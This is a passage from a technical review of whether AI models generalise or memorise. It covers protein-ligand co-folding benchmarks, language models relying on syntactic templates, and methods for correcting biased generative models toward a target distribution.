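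On PoseBusters, a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed over 93% of ligands correctly when given the binding site, compared with about 60% for the docking program AutoDock Vina.

### Sorting test cases by familiarity

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested how much of this success depends on familiar cases. They had released an earlier version as *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes (proteins with their ligands) published after September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they compared. They scored each complex against the training data:

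similarity = 100 × (share of the pocket that aligns) × (overlap of the two ligand poses)

If 80% of a pocket aligns with one in the training data, and the ligands' shapes and chemical features overlap by half, the similarity score is 40. Each test complex gets the score of its closest match in the training data.

All four models succeeded less often as similarity fell. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* describes the decline as nearly linear, down to about 20% for the most novel poses. Morehead and Cheng (2024) used another benchmark and also found that novel poses were difficult for AlphaFold 3.

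This decline is hard to see in an average score because most new structures resemble old ones. In PoseBusters, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50. In a later comparison on 702 complexes from Runs N' Poses, a randomly chosen AlphaFold 3 pose was within 2 Å of the true pose 77.6% of the time. But 273 of those complexes had a similarity above 80, and only 12 had a similarity below 20.

The models usually found the right pocket and predicted its shape fairly well. Even complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40 shared, on average, more than 60% of their protein sequence with their closest match. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore attribute the errors mainly to unfamiliar ligand poses in otherwise familiar pockets. In one case, every model gave part of a ligand the wrong handedness, although the input specified the correct one. This may be because the closest training ligand had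 a similar group in that position.

More training data helped only by making more cases familiar. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more entries than its predecessor, which moved many test complexes into higher similarity ranges, but it did no better at a given similarity. Similarly, for rolling balls, more videos at familiar speeds did not help with faster ones. Variety did seem to help, since most of the successes at low similarity involved ligands whose close relatives appeared in more than 100 training complexes, often in many different proteins.

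### Are unfamiliar cases simply harder?

The low-similarity cases might also involve harder chemistry, in which case even a model that had learned physics would do worse on them. To check, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program each protein's true shape and the location of its pocket, then scored only the best of 25 poses. The program did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar ligands were not especially hard to place once the protein had the right shape.

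This check does not measure how hard it is to predict that shape. When the docking program used AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, its success also fell as similarity decreased. Unfamiliar complexes might involve larger changes in the protein, which would make them harder for any method that starts from a sequence.

A comparison with copying is more direct evidence of recall. The researchers took the closest training complex, modelled the new protein on it, laid the new ligand over the old one and adjusted the atoms slightly. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3 when judged by RMSD alone. The method can't be used to make real predictions, because finding the closest complex required knowing the new complex's structure. The comparison shows that recall would be enough to achieve much of AlphaFold 3's success, but not that AlphaFold 3 works this way.

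*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found a similar result for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Co-folding models did substantially worse on complexes that differed from their training data than on a standard test set. Docking did better on those complexes than on the standard set, so they were evidently not harder for every method.

### Breaking the binding site

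Another way to test for physics is to change a familiar protein so that the ligand should no longer bind. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with CDK2, a protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP in three ways:

- With glycine, which has almost no side chain, so most of the contacts that hold ATP disappear.
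- With phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings should fill the pocket.
- With amino acids of very different size and polarity, for example a large one in place of a small one.

The tests covered AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine substitutions, all four left ATP in essentially the same pose. With phenylalanine substitutions, some moved it partly, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept it entirely inside the pocket. With dissimilar amino acids, ATP again stayed in the original site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The results were much the same for a MEK1 complex that was not in the training data, except that RoseTTAFold All-Atom never predicted the correct pose.

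Masters and colleagues then made the same three kinds of change to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly in the intact proteins stayed where they were. High confidence did not rule this out. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% were correct for the intact proteins, and 42% to 52% still had the original pose after the changes.

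The researchers checked their expectations for CDK2 with physical simulations. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the intact protein and 42% of the time in the glycine version, but never in the other two versions. Because ATP can still bind to the glycine version, that test is weak evidence against the models, much weaker than the other two.

Changes to the ligand also gave mixed results. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with a positively charged group, all four models left the ligand almost in place, although the simulations never reproduced the original pose. With three such groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket. The researchers also blocked glucose's hydrogen bonds by adding methyl groups one at a time. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first, which they count as the expected response. But in their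 simulations, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time and binding collapsed only with the second, so Chai-1 moved it out too early.

One likely cause is the alignment of related sequences. A search with the altered protein probably finds the same relatives, so much of the model's input does not change. The model can then use the protein's family as a shortcut to predict the pose. This works for natural proteins, whose relatives usually have similar pockets, but fails when researchers change only the pocket. Simple memorisation of common proteins fits the evidence less well, because Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and how strongly a prediction responded to the changes.

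The test's unusual setup also limits what it can establish. Lu and Huang point out that structure models often train only on molecules that bind. Their training data then contain no examples of failed binding, and the models have to place the ligand somewhere. The results show that the models give too little weight to the chemistry of the pocket, but the partial movements suggest that it still has some effect on their predictions.

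### Newer models on unfamiliar complexes

If scarce data and poor handling of geometry cause these failures, more training data and built-in geometric rules should reduce them. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic et al., 2025) uses both. Its training data includes a large set of artificial complexes, made by placing virtual ligands in known proteins with physics-based methods. Its diffusion module has rotational symmetry built in, so it doesn't have to learn from examples that rotating a molecule leaves its structure unchanged.

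Pearl's reported success rate on Runs N' Poses is 85.2%, on the subset of 702 complexes. This counts a complex as solved if at least one of five poses is both physically valid and within 2 Å. The advantage depends on that choice:

| Model | Best of five poses | One random pose |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 85.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 74.4% | 61.1% |
| Boltz-1x | 74.3% | 69.9% |

Boltz-1x is a version of Boltz-1 that uses physical rules during sampling to prevent impossible structures. With a single pose, it does about as well as Pearl. A drug designer would also have to pick the best of the five poses, and Dobles and colleagues found that the models' confidence scores did this no better than chance.

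Dobles and colleagues' charts show Pearl ahead on the least familiar complexes, those with similarity below 20. But these are only the 12 complexes mentioned earlier, so one more success or failure changes the success rate by about eight percentage points. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, reads the same charts as evidence that every method still struggles with unfamiliar complexes. Dobles and colleagues themselves say signs of memorisation remain.

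Pearl's results on its developer's private test set are better evidence of progress. The set contains 111 structures from the company's drug programmes, chosen to be unlike public data. With five poses, Pearl solved 62.0% of them and Boltz-1x solved 36.6%. With one pose, the figures were 40.2% and 28.6%. In a separate experiment, a smaller version of Pearl improved steadily as the share of synthetic complexes in its training data rose. This supports the view that synthetic data contributed to Pearl's gains, although the researchers did not report the improvement separately for familiar and unfamiliar complexes.

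IsoDDE, a system from Isomorphic Labs, made a larger gain on the least familiar complexes in February 2026. Clinlabint reports that it succeeded on 50% of such complexes in Runs N' Poses, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. One example from Isomorphic Labs, which AlphaFold 3 got wrong, is a ligand in a pocket that stays hidden until something binds there. The low success rates of earlier models were therefore not a fixed limit, though IsoDDE still failed on half of the least familiar complexes.

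Ordinary co-folding models can also correctly place many new ligands in a single pocket. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compared predictions with 489 new structures of one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å of their experimental positions. Some poses were right even though the predicted protein shape was wrong, and the models missed rare changes in the protein's shape.

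### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two different folds. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, is a bundle of helices when the protein is inactive and a set of flat strands when it is active. Both folds come from the same sequence, so a model that predicts only the better-known one has not captured all of the physics.

In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) argue that when a protein can switch between two folds, models find the second mainly by recalling it from training. They cite a test of several AlphaFold versions on 92 of these proteins whose second fold was in the training data. The models found that fold for only 35% of the proteins, even after generating about 300,000 structures. They succeeded for one of seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. This comparison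 is weak by itself, because a true success rate of 35% would give at most one success in about 23% of samples of seven.

Researchers disagree about how AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, sometimes finds a protein's second fold. Wayment-Steele and colleagues sorted related sequences into clusters and gave AlphaFold 2 one cluster at a time. For RfaH and another protein, Mad2, 12 of 345 clusters produced a fold known from experiment at least half the time. Known folds appeared less often when they shuffled the columns of the alignment, which should destroy the record of which amino acids mutate together. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 was using those paired mutations to predict the fold.

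Lee and Porter reply that the model also needs to have seen the fold. They gave the same 12 clusters to CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers had retrained without the second folds. None of the 1,200 structures it predicted matched the experiments. CFold predicts 57% of alternative shapes in general, but mostly where the change is small or moderate.

The two results are compatible, because paired mutations could help AlphaFold 2 choose between folds it has already learned but not be enough for it to predict a new one. CFold's failure supports this reading, but retraining on different data may also have made CFold worse at interpreting alignments. Lee and Porter's other evidence does not depend on CFold. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicted the second fold from a single sequence, with no related sequences to compare.

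### Measuring how often a model produces each shape

All these tests look at the structures a model readily generates. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, measured the rare ones too. A shape that Boltz-2 produces once in 100,000 attempts would take about 100,000 ordinary runs to find. Transition path sampling gets there faster:

1. Generate a structure and keep a record of the random noise used at every step.
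2. Choose a step, leave everything before it unchanged, and alter the noise from there on.
3. Finish the run to get a new structure.
4. Accept it with probability min(1, e^(V(old) − V(new))), where the penalty V grows for shapes that have already come up often. If it is rejected, keep the old structure.
5. At the end, weight each structure by e^V to undo the effect of the penalty and recover the model's own frequencies.

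The results suggest that the models both learn physics and recall known structures. For EF-Tu, a protein that helps bacteria build other proteins, Boltz-2 produced a shape between the known closed and open ones, and the training data contained nothing like it. One standard formula for molecular energy has a minimum at that shape, as it would for a real intermediate, but a second formula does not, so the evidence that the shape is real is only partial.

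The predicted frequencies were much less accurate. In experiments, the small protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but only 0.0025% of Boltz-2's predictions were outside the folded state. The crystal structure of EF-Tu is open when the protein carries the molecule GDP, but only 0.0009% of Boltz-2's predictions came near that shape. The open structure was in the training data, so recalling the matching example cannot explain this error.

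Hasyim also examined three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In the first, the correct pose closely resembled a training example, so either physics or recall could explain the result. In the second, Boltz-2 gave a 74% probability to a correct pose that was unlike anything in training. In the third, every pose it favoured was at least 20 Å from the correct one and resembled the training ligands much more closely. Hasyim picked these cases to cover different levels of similarity to the training data, so they show that both behaviours occur in the same model, but not how often.

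Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 has learned many plausible shapes but gives them the wrong probabilities, and suggests further training against calculated energies. This resembles the view that a model's last step is fitted to the wrong population, since crystals favour stable, tightly packed shapes while proteins in a cell keep moving. Correcting the probabilities could make Boltz-2 generate EF-Tu's open form more often, but it would not fix the third complex, for which sampling found no correct pose.

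## Do language models answer from the form of a sentence?

The form of a question can hint at its answer. If most questions about countries in a training set have the form "Where is X located?", a model that has learned only this pattern can guess that the answer is a country. Training to predict text rewards this guess whenever it is right. A chatbot also reads the question before it predicts the answer, the same order in which autoregressive classifiers relied on shortcuts on CivilComments. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that grammar and meaning are partly separable in a model's internal activations, so a model can use grammar as a separate cue.

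Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training text. "Where is Paris located?", for example, runs adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A domain, in their sense, is a subject area such as geography or cuisine. A template t is spuriously predictive in a domain d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. Bayes' rule shows how much the form then reveals:

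p(d | t) / p(d) = p(t | d) / p(t)

Suppose 4% of all questions are about geography, and 60% of geography questions share a form that only 3% of all questions have. A question with that form is 20 times as likely as the average question to be about geography, so the form alone raises the probability from 4% to 80%.

### One sentence form for each relation

To control what the models had seen, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on 21,606 sentences built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Paris to France, through a relation such as country, occupation or genre. Each relation had its own template with neutral wording, so only a sentence's form indicated its relation.

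The tests then varied the words, the form or both. The table shows each variation for an example about Paris, first as the question Shaib and colleagues use to explain the idea and then as a sentence like those the models had to complete. The accuracies are averages over all relations for the largest instruction-tuned model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Version | Question | Sentence to complete | Relation's own template | Another relation's template |
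|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 13% | 24% |
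| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | 84% | 50% |

In the last column, the model might have to complete a sentence about Paris and France in the form it had learned for genres: "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with". Shaib and colleagues tested three sizes of OLMo-2, each with and without instruction tuning. When prompts used the exact wording of a template, average accuracy fell from 93% to 42% if the template belonged to another relation.

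The models had clearly learned to use the form, but there are two reasons to doubt that form overrode meaning. The neutral sentences could express more than one relation, so the wrong template leaves the question ambiguous. In one published example, the expected answer for the United Kingdom was London, but the model was given the template for countries and answered "England", which is also a good completion. The antonyms are also a weak test, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is more or less to be connected.

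Zewe reports in MIT News that models often still gave the correct answer when a question was complete nonsense. In the controlled experiment, though, form alone was usually not enough, since no model scored above 28% with random words.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training prompts built from fixed templates. They could not see most of these models' training data, so they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model had already answered correctly with it. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with the reworded in-domain templates and 48% with the other reworded templates. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

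This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. Some templates may be clearer than others, and sorting them by success would then produce a gap even without any link between form and subject. Of the models tested, only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for the others speculative. They also found that reliance on form can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

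### What a pair of questions can show

A model that gives a wrong answer may simply not know the right one. But if it answers correctly when the same content is worded differently, it has the knowledge and the wording caused the error. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) took mathematics questions that models had failed and reworded them into more familiar sentence patterns. The models then solved many of them, so the arithmetic had not caused those failures.

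Such pairs have to be scored question by question, because a model could answer 80% of questions correctly in each of two wordings and still get only 60% right in both, if it fails on different questions each time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed the overall share of each type of answer by only about three percentage points, so it also counts how often a model is right on every wording. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example, and that no phrasing was reliably the best.

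A pair can also keep the form and change what the question requires. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. The altered version has no trick, because he rides out on Monday.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while a hundred people scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. In about nine out of ten of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated a straightforward question as a trick question.

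Part of this comes from models recalling particular texts. Given the first 40% of each riddle, some models could continue up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve the original version of a riddle they had memorised, and less likely to solve the altered version. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that links grammar to a kind of answer from one that remembers a particular famous riddle.

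Testing only one side of a pair can flatter a model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, start from a question that many chatbots got wrong: whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Driving is right, because the car has to be there. But a model that always recommends driving would also pass, and would fail only if the errand were to buy a gift card. The misleading cue here is the short distance, not the grammar, but the same scoring works for either. Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs and calculated:

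S = p(drive | the car is needed) − p(drive | the car is not needed)

Here "drive" stands for whichever action the hidden requirement calls for. S is 1 for a model that always responds to the requirement and 0 for one that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied but acted as if it applied in 18% of the cases where it didn't, so its S was 0.82, fourth among ten models. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest S, 0.88, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.41. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, which is slightly inflated because their agreement also determined which questions were kept.

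### Are the altered questions just strange?

A model may fail an altered question because the wording is unnatural or unclear. Some of the altered riddles are odd, such as "What is not full of holes and can still hold water?" Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer to allow for ambiguity, and the gap remained. Li and colleagues had five people judge every version and kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action. They planned to require an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5, but lowered the threshold to 3 because even the unedited questions averaged 3.96.

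Complexity is a less likely explanation. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) found that rewordings that made models fail were very similar in length and grammatical depth to those that didn't.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises used to train Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. Those exercises require very short answers. On the rewritten questions, Tülu 3 wrote 70% less, often answering with a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2, a control model with a different training set, hardly changed. If the new style had made the questions confusing, Qwen2's accuracy should have dropped too.

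Murray and colleagues also traced one such habit to training data. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, but Tülu 3, whose data is public, has a similar fault. About 250 of its 940,000 training examples train it to reject false premises, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" When asked a question of the same form about Benjamin Franklin and the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that he invented it.

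Murray and colleagues then retrained the model on different mixtures of data. When they removed some of those 250 examples or added questions of the same form about real inventions, the model rejected fewer true facts and still rejected over 90% of the false ones. This is the best evidence that form can become a shortcut in ordinary training, because changing the data changed the model's behaviour.

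Models sometimes favour meaning over form. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) kept the grammar of complicated sentences fixed and replaced expected events with unexpected ones, such as doctors delivering mail. Models often relied on what was plausible and misidentified who did what.

### Size, reasoning and later training

Results from 2024 suggested that larger models may be more likely to answer from the form of a sentence. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor encouraged the lawyer" does not follow from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", though the two share their main words. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the largest Llama 2 chat model said that nearly every such sentence followed and got only 3.6% of these cases right,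 while the smallest got 75.3%. When the prompt also asked the largest model to reason step by step, its score rose to 66.2%. These models are now several generations old.

Newer results still show no steady benefit from size. In the experiment with Wikipedia facts, using another relation's template lowered accuracy by 51, 41 and 54 percentage points for instruction-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Larger models did handle paraphrases of a relation's own template better, with accuracy rising from 53% to 84%. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that trigger a given fault. Of the final prompts, 52% triggered needless contradictions in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's three models, and 9% did in Opus 4.5, the largest. For unnecessary computer code, the figures were 28% and 32%.

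Ordinary rewording now has little effect on the average results of leading models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models across 262 reworded decision problems. In a 50-item check in *PersistBench* (2026), rewording changed one failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. These findings are consistent with the riddle results, because a natural paraphrase rarely makes a question look like one that needs a different kind of answer, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

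The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, so 50.7% may be too low for models that reason before they answer. Li and colleagues used each model's default reasoning settings, and the results still ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested whether models that score robots' attempts to follow an instruction change their scores when the instruction is reworded. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

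Written reasoning can itself contain a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models on worked solutions in which an irrelevant detail, such as whether the answer came at an odd or even position, matched the right answer. When the detail no longer matched the right answer, the models usually still followed it. Models with another design, which hid the detail from the step being computed, stayed accurate.

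Later training doesn't reliably remove the problem either. When given another relation's template, instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 lost 49 points on average, and versions without instruction tuning lost 53. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced spurious correlations in models' reasoning. But Murray and colleagues found that it could either strengthen or weaken a habit. When they added mathematical typesetting code to ordinary problems, Tülu 3 more often wrote as if it were running software it didn't have, even after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

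Sadrieh found that training on many phrasings of each instruction raised accuracy but did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent across phrasings. One reason may be that different phrasings change the network's parameters in different directions. For 57% of the trained parameters, at least two phrasings implied opposite changes, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Sadrieh instead took the majority direction for each parameter and averaged only the changes in that direction. In models where every parameter was trained, this nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same question, with little loss of accuracy.

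## Can a biased generator be corrected towards a target domain?

A generator that copies its training data faithfully has the wrong frequencies for a target domain that differs from that data. Researchers have tried to correct these frequencies in the training loss, during fine-tuning, and during sampling. Every method needs some information about the target, which may be a set of examples, a stated frequency or just a description.

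### Weighting the training loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training distribution, although the user cares about the average over the target domain. If ℓ(x) is the loss on an example x, multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) gives:

target loss = Σ p_target(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) · [p_target(x) / p_train(x)] · ℓ(x)

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w(x). Averaging the loss over the training examples, weighted by w(x), therefore estimates the loss on the target domain. *Importance Weighted Generative Networks* (Diesendruck, Elenberg and colleagues, 2018) applied this identity to generators trained on a skewed selection of cases.

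With the coloured digits, the 1,900 bias-aligned images get a weight of 0.53 and the 100 bias-conflicting ones a weight of 10, so each group has a total weight of 1,000. Half of the training signal now comes from 100 images. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted images that would give an equally precise average, measures the cost:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

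This gives 380 images, or 19% of the 2,000. For a balanced target, the share is 4ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of images that are bias-aligned. It falls to 2% at ρ = 0.995. At ρ = 1, the method fails because there are no bias-conflicting images to upweight.

The effect of the weights depends on the model's inputs. If the model receives only the digit, its optimal noise prediction is an average over both backgrounds, and the weights shift that average so that an ideal model would generate red and green zeros equally often. If the model receives both digit and colour, each combination has its own optimal prediction, and multiplying the loss on green zeros by 10 doesn't change it. The user then decides how many green zeros to request, and the weights can improve their quality only because the network has limited capacity and few green zeros to learn from.

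### Estimating the weights

In most datasets nobody knows the weight of each image. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, estimate it from a small reference set drawn from the target domain. They train a classifier to tell reference images from biased ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability c of being from the reference set, then:

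w = c / (1 − c)

A green zero is ten times as common in a balanced reference set as in the biased data, so an ideal classifier gives it c = 10/11 and hence a weight of 10. The method needs no colour labels, but it assumes that the two sets contain the same kinds of images and differ only in how often each occurs.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a GAN, with a biased set of celebrity photographs that was 90% women and a balanced reference set that ranged from a tenth of its size to the same size. Weighting reduced the error in the gender balance by 49.3% on average compared with equal weights. One batch of 100 generated faces had 52 women and 48 men. A GAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces, so the biased images were useful. Image quality fell slightly, and Choi and colleagues point out that the additional men vary less in other ways because they all derive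 from a small number of training images.

However, the classifier can be badly overconfident. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) trained one on faces, using a biased set that was 80% women and a reference set an eighth of its size. It gave more than three quarters of the biased images a weight below 0.01. If the reference set was evenly split, the correct weights were about 0.6 for women and 2.5 for men. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the reference images, and the generator learned little from the biased ones.

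Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the weights from noisy images, separately for each noise level, because noise hides the details that make the classifier overconfident. The best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy one depends on how common each clean image is, so it differs between the biased data and the target. To account for this, their loss also shifts what the network learns to predict in the direction that makes a noisy image more typical of the target.

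They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with a reference set 5% as large as the biased set. The score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the generated images as a group are from real ones, so lower is better. Training without correction scored 12.99. The noise-dependent weights alone scored 13.27, the push alone 11.62, and both together 11.51, so nearly all of the gain came from the push. Weights estimated from clean images scored 15.79, which is worse than no correction.

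The correction was incomplete on the celebrity photographs. Women without black hair made up 46.5% of the dataset, and the target was 25%. Their share of the generated images was 42.8% without correction, 34.6% with ordinary weights and 31.0% with the new method.

A text prompt might replace the reference set. CLIP's score for how well an image matches a text estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more common the image is given that text than it is overall. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "A photo of pets" to weight the training data of a new CLIP model. This raised accuracy on a test with pet photographs by 2 to 8 percentage points partway through training. They did not try the method on a generator, and to avoid numerical overflow they had to make the weights much more even than the theory requires.

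### Fine-tuning with a corrected target

Weighting the loss usually means training a model again for every new target domain. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, start from a finished diffusion model instead. Their method, DR-Diff, is for models that receive both a label and other attributes, such as a digit and a colour. In its target domain, the label and the attributes are independent, which gives this weight:

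w = p(label) / p(label given the attributes)

For the digits this is again 0.53 or 10. Fine-tuning then repeats four steps:

1. Add random noise ε to a training example.
2. Run the original model, which stays frozen, to get its estimate of the noise, ε̂.
3. Calculate a pseudo-target, ε̃ = ε̂ + η · w · (ε − ε̂), where η is a step size.
4. Train a copy of the model to predict ε̃, using the ordinary squared error.

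The pseudo-target corrects the original model's errors, and corrects them more strongly for rare combinations. Suppose that the original prediction for some noisy input differs from the best possible one by e. If the copy fits the pseudo-targets perfectly, the remaining difference is (1 − ηw) · e. This is smaller than e whenever ηw lies between 0 and 2, so the error falls for every input if:

η < 2 / (largest weight)

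When the largest weight is 10, the step size must be below 0.2. At 0.1, the copy reaches the best possible prediction for green zeros but removes only about 5% of the difference for red ones. At 0.25, it overshoots on green zeros, and their squared difference grows to 2.25 times its original size.

The proof does little to show that DR-Diff corrects bias, because it holds for any positive weights below the limit, including wrong ones. If every weight is 1 and the step size is 1, the pseudo-target is the true noise and the method becomes ordinary training. The proof also assumes unlimited data. Any advantage over further ordinary training must therefore come from how DR-Diff uses limited data and capacity, and only experiments can show whether it has one.

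DR-Diff is named after doubly robust estimators in statistics, which give the right answer if either of two components is right. DR-Diff has this property only partly. If the original model is perfect, wrong weights do no harm, because there is no average error for them to multiply. If the weights are right but the original model is wrong, the update moves towards the right answer but may not reach it. Sakurai and Yamanishi therefore call the method "pseudo-doubly robust".

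They also assume that the recorded attributes account for everything that influences both the label and the output, and that every combination of label and attributes has some chance of occurring in the training data. In their experiments they set η to 1 and capped the weights at 1.9 to stay below the limit. With the same cap on the coloured digits, a green zero would count 3.6 times as much as a red one, instead of 19 times.

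Sakurai and Yamanishi measured the distance between generated and true points for very rare combinations in two artificial datasets of 5,000 points each. On the harder dataset, a spiral in ten dimensions, the median distance was 4.79 for the original model, 3.77 for a model trained from scratch with weights, and 3.66 for DR-Diff. DR-Diff's fine-tuning took 40 passes through the data, while training from scratch took 200. On the easier dataset, the original model was already good, and DR-Diff only reduced the distance from 0.73 to 0.72.

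DR-Diff still achieved nearly a third as much improvement on the spiral with random weights between 0 and 1.9. Accurate weights therefore matter, but some of the benefit comes from the additional training. The comparison did not include a model given 40 more passes of ordinary training, which would have separated the two effects better.

The tests on real data measured whether generated examples could make a classifier fairer. LSAC contains records of 21,791 law students, and the classifier predicts who will pass the bar exam. Jigsaw contains online comments, which were converted into lists of numbers, and the classifier predicts which are toxic. The researchers found the training cases that a first classifier got wrong, generated new cases with the same attributes and both possible labels, and fine-tuned the classifier on them. The gap in the table is the difference in false positive rates,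 in percentage points, between white and non-white students for LSAC, and between comments that do and don't mention Black people for Jigsaw.

| Method | LSAC: accuracy | LSAC: gap | Jigsaw: accuracy | Jigsaw: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 91.1% | 51.1 | 91.0% | 8.2 |
| Duplicating the misclassified cases | 90.2% | 30.5 | 90.5% | 11.9 |
| Weighting the classifier's loss | 90.2% | 14.5 | 90.8% | 0.3 |
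| DR-Diff | 90.7% | 43.7 | 90.8% | 4.6 |

DR-Diff reduced both gaps and lowered accuracy only slightly, but weighting the classifier's loss reduced the gaps much more. With weighting, however, the classifier predicted that 99% of the non-white students who failed would pass, and it caught only 25% of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people, down from 47%. These results come from a single run. Sakurai and Yamanishi didn't generate examples with the uncorrected model for comparison, so the benefit may come from adding generated cases with both labels rather than from DR-Diff's correction.

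### Stating a frequency instead of collecting examples

Sometimes a user knows what frequency is wanted but has no examples from the target domain. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the distribution that meets the stated frequency and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has a simple form:

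p_new(x) ∝ p_original(x) · exp(α · h(x))

Here h(x) is 1 if the output has the property and 0 otherwise, and α is the number that makes the property appear at the target frequency. If 10% of generated engineers are women and the target is 50%, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:1. The weight of every image of a woman is therefore multiplied by exp(α) = 9, so α is about 2.2. Prior correction for classifiers changes the odds in the same way.

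All images of women get the same factor, so the mix of images among the women doesn't change, but the overall frequency of other attributes can. If 60% of the generated women smile and 20% of the men do, the share of engineers who smile rises from 24% to 40%. The user could prevent this by also stating a frequency for smiling, which adds a second α and h to the formula. No factor can help if the original model never generates women, because zero times any factor is zero.

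The formula describes the goal, and two algorithms fine-tune a model towards it. Both generate samples and check each one for the property, using any classifier or program. CGM-relax minimises this loss:

(observed frequency − target frequency)² + λ · (divergence from the original model)

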